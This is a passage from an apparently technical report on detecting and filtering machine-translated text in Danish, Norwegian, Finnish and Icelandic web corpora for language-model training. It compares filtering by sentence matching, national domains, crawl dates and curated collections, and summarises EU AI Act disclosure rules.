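Better translations are also harder for some detectors to identify. On longer passages, mDeBERTa detected 88% of the lowest-quality translations but 55% of the highest-quality ones, while XLM-R detected just over 80% of both.

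### Removing sentences found in many languages

Matching sentences across languages, as Thompson and colleagues did to count translations, can find translated text even when it contains no mistakes. If a jacket's product page exists in English, Finnish and Danish, a program can match a perfect Swedish version to the others. Such a filter would work best on good translations, because the worst ones may not match their originals. Rules or human readers would have to catch those.

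The developer has to decide how many languages a sentence can appear in before the filter removes it. In Thompson's collection of matched sentences, 57% appeared in at least three languages, but only 12% in eight or more. A limit of three would remove a lot of legitimate text, such as carefully translated laws and manuals. A limit of eight would keep more of that text, but it would also keep machine-translated text from a shop that sells in only five countries.

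Matching sentences across languages also doesn't show which version came first. If a Danish furniture maker writes its own descriptions and has them translated into ten languages, the filter would remove the original Danish text too. Deleting single sentences would leave gaps in the pages, so it would be better to remove a page only when most of its sentences have matches.

Comparing billions of sentences takes a lot of computation, but part of the work has already been done for many languages. Oepen and colleagues have released a collection of about 230 million documents from HPLT 3.0, aligned across English and 28 other European languages, not including Swedish. Researchers could look up which Danish or Finnish pages have counterparts in many languages, read a few hundred of them, and estimate how many are machine-translated commerce text.

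### What filtering costs

Every filter removes some good text, and more of some kinds than others. Dialect text may be lost as early as language identification. A northern Norwegian might write *æ e* for "I am" where standard Bokmål has *jeg er*. A language identifier trained mostly on standard text will probably assign such a page a lower confidence score, and FineWeb2 discards the pages with the lowest scores. The Finnish question about fogged windows in a house from 1963 could fail a rule that lines should end in punctuation, although it's the kind of everyday Finnish that a translated corpus lacks.

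Classifiers for educational value favour textbooks by design. JQL's raters, who had backgrounds in computer science, physics, mathematics and English studies, rated how educational each page was, so a recipe or a thread about winter tyres would probably score low. The tests used to judge the filters have the same bias. ARC and MMLU consist of exam questions, so a filter that keeps textbook prose raises a model's score, and a weaker grasp of slang or idiom doesn't lower it.

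Messmer and colleagues found some evidence that the loss of variety is not too serious. When they mixed 5% or 10% of unfiltered text back into their strictly filtered German, French and Chinese data, the results for their best method hardly changed. Informal text can also pass the filter, since the page their FastText classifier scored highest was a forum thread. But the thread was about a logic exercise, and none of these tests measured how naturally a model writes.

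Strict filters also leave little text in a smaller language. Messmer and colleagues released a filtered corpus in 20 languages that keeps 10% of the pages in each. The Danish part has about 4 million documents, or roughly 11 billion tokens if they are of average length. A model trained on 100 billion tokens would go through this text about nine times. Their Danish experiment kept 65% of pages, so it is weak evidence of how well the much stricter released version works.

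Some repetition does little damage. MADLAD-400 has only 22 billion tokens of Norwegian and 34 billion of Finnish, so the models in HPLT's comparison were trained on the Norwegian text about five times and the Finnish text about three times. MADLAD-400 still came first on average over the seven languages. Nine passes are harder to justify, since Mohri and colleagues found that larger models eventually do better on unfiltered text.

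Filtering also makes the remaining translations harder to detect. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 pages contains 60 clumsy translations and 40 fluent ones, and a filter removes 50 of the clumsy ones and nothing else. A reader who recognises only clumsy translations would report that translated pages had fallen from 6% of the corpus to about 1%. The true share would have fallen from 10% to 5.3%, and four out of five remaining translations would be fluent.

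## Corpora with known sources

A filter based on wording will keep a perfect Swedish translation of the jacket page. Developers can instead select pages by web address, publisher or date. They can keep only certain parts of the web, or collect text only from publishers they know.

### National domains

The simplest rule is to keep only pages whose address ends in the country's domain. In HPLT 3.0, this would keep about three quarters of the Danish and Icelandic documents. Oepen and colleagues report shares of 73% for Nynorsk (.no), 83% for Czech (.cz) and 87% for Faroese (.fo).

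The rule's value depends on what share of the translated pages are outside .dk, which nobody seems to have measured. Suppose machine-translated commerce text makes up 8% of Danish documents, and 60% of it is outside .dk. Keeping only .dk pages would lower its share to 4.3%. It would also discard about four good pages, such as a Danish blogger's posts at a .com address, for every translated page it removed.

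The Czech data suggest that a national domain is weak protection against unnatural text. HPLT's readers marked 24–30% of the Czech documents as unnatural, and only 17% are outside .cz. Even if every page outside .cz were unnatural, unnatural .cz pages would make up at least 7% of the corpus. The readers' figure may be too high because one was much stricter than the other, but spammers can also buy national domains.

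A crawler can also use the national domain as a starting point instead of a limit. *Icelandic web corpus MaCoCu-is 1.0* describes a 2021 crawl that began with .is and extended to other domains. This can recover Icelandic text on .com addresses, but it can also bring foreign catalogues back into the corpus.

### An Icelandic comparison

The best test of a national-domain corpus is Icelandic. In *A Warm Start and a Clean Crawled Corpus*, Snæbjarnarson, Símonarson and colleagues (2022) searched Common Crawl's index for addresses containing .is to avoid downloading the rest of the web. They found 63.5 million pages from 2008 to March 2020, or 687 GB compressed. Removing menus and text in other languages left 29 GB. Removing duplicate documents, and then any three consecutive lines that had already appeared together, left 4.9 GB.

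The researchers trained small language models of the same design on this crawl, on the Icelandic part of mC4, and on the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, a curated collection of mostly news and legal text. In a random sample of the mC4 text, they found a fair amount of bad machine translation. They then fine-tuned each model on several language tasks.

| Training text | Size | Word classes (accuracy) | Names (F1) | Finding errors (F1) |
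|---|---|---|---|---|
| .is crawl | 4.9 GB | 98.3% | 91.3% | 71.0% |
| Icelandic Gigaword | 8.2 GB | 98.3% | 91.1% | 71.3% |
| Icelandic mC4 | about 8 GB | 97.6% | 89.6% | 57.7% |

The model trained on the .is crawl did about as well as the one trained on the curated collection, although the crawl was much smaller. The mC4 model was slightly worse at most tasks but much worse at finding mistakes in Icelandic sentences. It found 42% of the faulty words, compared with 58% for the other two models. For all three, more than 90% of the words they flagged were faulty. The mC4 model may have missed more mistakes because its training data contained a lot of broken Icelandic, which made mistakes harder to distinguish from normal text.

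This doesn't show that the domain made the difference, because Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also cleaned the .is crawl much more thoroughly than mC4. They think mC4 might do just as well after similar cleaning. Researchers could settle this by splitting the Icelandic mC4 pages into .is pages and all others, cleaning both the same way and training a model on each.

### Checking the largest sites

Developers can check individual websites instead of trusting a whole top-level domain such as .fi. This is much faster than reading random documents, because one decision about a site can keep or remove thousands of pages.

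Sketch Engine's *fiTenTen* describes a Finnish web corpus of 4.4 billion words, downloaded in 2019, 2020 and 2024. The company used a partly automatic method to check samples from the largest sites, which supplied 49% of the texts. It removed spam and poor-quality text but doesn't report how much. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues checked their South Slavic crawls in a similar way.

Checking only the largest sites misses bad text on smaller ones. If 10% of the Finnish texts had been bad, spread evenly over large and small sites, a perfect check of the largest sites would have lowered the share only to 5.4%. A network that spreads its pages over hundreds of small sites could avoid the check entirely. Large shops are easier to find this way, and a reviewer who opens the site can see things plain text doesn't show, such as a menu with 30 flags or a missing postal address.

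### Language versions and dates

Many sites also list their translations in the page's code. A tag called hreflang gives the language and address of another version of the page, so that search engines can send each visitor to the right one. If the Swedish jacket page lists versions in 25 languages, most of them are probably machine translations. A program can count these tags quickly, and the count doesn't depend on how fluent the translations are.

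The tags don't show how a page was translated. A hotel chain that hires translators uses the same tags as a shop that relies on machine translation, and a page originally written in Danish also lists its translations. Spammers can also leave the tags out. A high count is therefore a better reason to check a site than to delete it. Developers would also need to read the tags before extracting the text. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on Nordic web data.

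The crawl date is easier to use because web archives record it for every page. A page crawled in 2021 predates ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022, but could easily contain machine translation, as the Icelandic mC4 text and the Finnish examples from 2011 to 2014 do.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour older text. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found far more bad sites in their 2024 crawl than in the one from 2021–2022. But in HPLT 2.0, the newer Common Crawl data, which ended in 2020, had less unnatural text than the older data. A cut-off at 2022 would also remove several years of Danish news and much of HPLT 3.0, which includes every Common Crawl snapshot since 2020 but only about half of the earlier ones.

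A page's date may help in choosing how to check for machine translation. Machine translations from before late 2016 tend to have obvious errors, so a classifier trained on such errors has a good chance of detecting these translations. For recent pages, information about the site is more useful than such a classifier.

### Collections from known publishers

The stricter approach is to build a corpus from chosen collections, such as newspapers, laws and books. Several Nordic projects have done this, with different rules about what to accept.

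| Collection | Size | Terms | Missing or scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic Pile | 1.2 TB, including English | Never released | Known origin for much of the web text |
| Norwegian Colossal Corpus, updated version | About 7 billion words | Mostly open | Most books and newspapers under copyright |
| Danish Gigaword | About 1 billion words | Creative Commons | Fiction and newswire |
| Danish Dynaword | 4.8 billion tokens | Open licences only | Social media |
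| Icelandic Gigaword, as used in 2022 | 1.4 billion tokens | Public | Literature and forum posts |

The largest and least selective of them is *The Nordic Pile* (Öhman, Verlinden and colleagues, 2023), which combined text in Danish, Icelandic, Norwegian, Swedish and English, mostly from existing datasets. Much of it came from Common Crawl through collections such as mC4, so it probably included some of the bad Icelandic translations. Öhman and colleagues used 16 filters, including a blocklist of web addresses, which they skipped for documents with no address. Other filters removed text that was repetitive or had too few common words, but none was designed to detect translation.

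Danish Gigaword is smaller and more varied. *The Danish Gigaword Project* (2020) describes a corpus meant to represent the whole language, and reports plans to add more fiction, newswire and texts from the 1800s. Even this corpus included about 100 million tokens from Common Crawl.

Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues (2025, *Dynaword*) left that part out when they built Danish Dynaword on top of Gigaword. They require a licence that others can verify. If an old book is in the public domain, the record should show why, for example by giving the year the author died. Such a record also shows who wrote the text. To the researchers' knowledge, Dynaword contains no machine-translated text, though it includes expert translations of European Parliament speeches. They rejected the Danish part of a large open collection because scanning errors had made most of it unreadable.

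Dynaword has a disproportionate amount of legal text, and it is less than a fifth of the size of the Danish FineWeb data, which has about 26 billion tokens. Training a model on 100 billion tokens would require about 21 passes through Dynaword.

Enevoldsen and colleagues compared Dynaword with Gigaword by training models with one billion parameters. The table shows the models' perplexity (lower is better) on Danish news from 2025, which was in neither collection.

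| Training text | New model | Existing Gemma model, trained further |
|---|---|---|
| Danish Gigaword | 29.4 | 9.2 |
| Dynaword, same amount | 25.4 | 9.1 |
| Dynaword, all of it | 23.6 | 8.9 |

Gemma scored 9.7 without extra Danish training. The choice of collection therefore mattered a great deal for a new model but very little for one that had already learned Danish elsewhere. The study did not include a model trained on Danish web text for comparison.

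Curated text can also leave out everyday language. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues counted the different word forms that occurred at least five times in each of their Icelandic corpora. Nearly a third of those in the .is crawl were missing from the Gigaword Corpus, even though that corpus was larger. Some of the missing forms must be typing errors and names, but others are probably words people use online that rarely appear in edited text.

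### Books and newspapers in Norway

Libraries hold far more text than any of these open collections. The National Library of Norway has digitised nearly every Norwegian-language book, along with about 85% of all newspapers that have appeared in Norway. For their experiment, de la Rosa and colleagues used 27 billion words of books and newspapers that publishers control. At 1.5 to 2 tokens per word, that is 41 to 54 billion tokens, about as much as all the Norwegian text in HPLT 3.0.

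The Norwegian government asked for the study after publishers and authors demanded payment for the use of their work. The researchers built two datasets. The first had 40 billion words of web text, code, public documents and freely usable books and newspapers, with the Norwegian part compiled in the same way as the Norwegian Colossal Corpus. The second added the restricted books and newspapers, plus more text in other languages to keep the balance between languages, for a total of 82 billion words. On each dataset, the researchers trained one model from scratch and one that started from Mistral 7B, which had been trained mainly on English. All four models had seven billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens.

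The scores below add up the results for nine skills, each worth up to 100 points.

| Training text | New model | Started from Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Without restricted books and newspapers | 414.0 | 480.3 |
| With them | 441.8 | 483.0 |

The new model gained 6.7% from the restricted text. It did better at summarising, judging sentiment and handling Norwegian grammar and idiom, but slightly worse at translation, fairness and truthfulness. The model that started from Mistral gained only 0.6%, which may be due to chance. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that extra text helps a model less when it has already trained on so much, or that Mistral's training data already included similar material.

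In a second experiment, they took the new model trained without restricted text and gave it 10,000 more training steps on one type of publication at a time.

| Extra training text | Total score | Norwegian grammar and idiom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 414.0 | 38.3 |
| Newspapers | 440.4 | 58.2 |
| Books written in Norwegian | 427.9 | 53.0 |
| Non-fiction | 427.4 | 52.5 |
| Translated books | 409.5 | 43.6 |
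| Fiction | 408.2 | 41.2 |

The paper describes fiction as the only addition that lowered the score, but its detailed results show that translated books also lowered it, by about 1%.

Translation may not explain the weaker result, because the translated books may include a lot of fiction and the two models have similar strengths and weaknesses. The translated collection was also only about a third as large as the Norwegian one, so the model went through it more often. All the gains are somewhat uncertain, because no model received 10,000 extra training steps on the original mixture for comparison.

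This is the closest existing test of whether books and newspapers could replace Norwegian web text. Text from two web collections, HPLT and CulturaX, made up about 70% of the first dataset but only 45% of the second. The models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the model trained from scratch on the second dataset used much less web text, yet it performed better. Replacing part of the web text with edited Norwegian therefore seems safe, and probably helps when training a model from scratch. Developers who start from a strong existing model, as many Nordic projects do, can expect a smaller benefit.

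The study did not test removing all web text. Without the restricted material, the books, newspapers and public documents in the first dataset come to only about 7 billion words, or 11 to 14 billion tokens. The core models were trained on about 270 billion tokens, so training on this text alone for as long would mean repeating it around 20 times.

Copyright also limits what developers can share. The researchers planned to publish the first dataset and its models, but after they presented the results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements. The project removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained new models that it could release. These performed about as well as the first ones.

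### What EU law requires developers to disclose

Outsiders can inspect Dynaword, but most commercial developers keep their training data secret. The EU's AI Act now requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including an open one, to publish a summary of its training data on a standard form. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

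In the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers name the large public datasets and the crawlers they used, and give the period of collection. They also list the top 10% of all scraped domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Ranking domains by size is useful because a shop with a huge translated catalogue is more likely to be on the list than a small local newspaper. If a developer scraped 20 million domains, the list would have two million names. Researchers could pick out the .dk and .se addresses, visit a few hundred at random and estimate how many belong to shops with machine-translated text. They could also search the list for known spam networks.

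They could learn much less from the list about how much translated text the model was trained on. The list gives only the main part of each address, such as example.com, so a shop's Danish and English pages share one entry. Developers don't have to state how much text came from each site, what language it was in or how they mixed their sources.

A developer who trains on a public dataset such as FineWeb2 has to name it if it is large enough. Naming it can reveal more than a list of domains, since anyone can download the dataset and look at the pages. But the summary doesn't have to show which of those pages the developer kept after filtering. The form also has a section on synthetic data, or AI-generated text. That section would probably cover articles that a developer translated for training, but not translations that a shop had already put on the web.

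Article 50 of the AI Act separately requires companies that provide text-generating systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. It is unclear whether the rule covers machine translation, because it exempts systems that don't substantially change the meaning of the user's input, and a translation program changes the words but is supposed to keep the meaning.

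Even if the rule covers translation, pages already online will remain unmarked. A shop may copy a translation into its catalogue without the mark, or use older software that never adds one. If the mark is in the page's code rather than its wording, developers will lose it when they extract the text, unless they look for it first.
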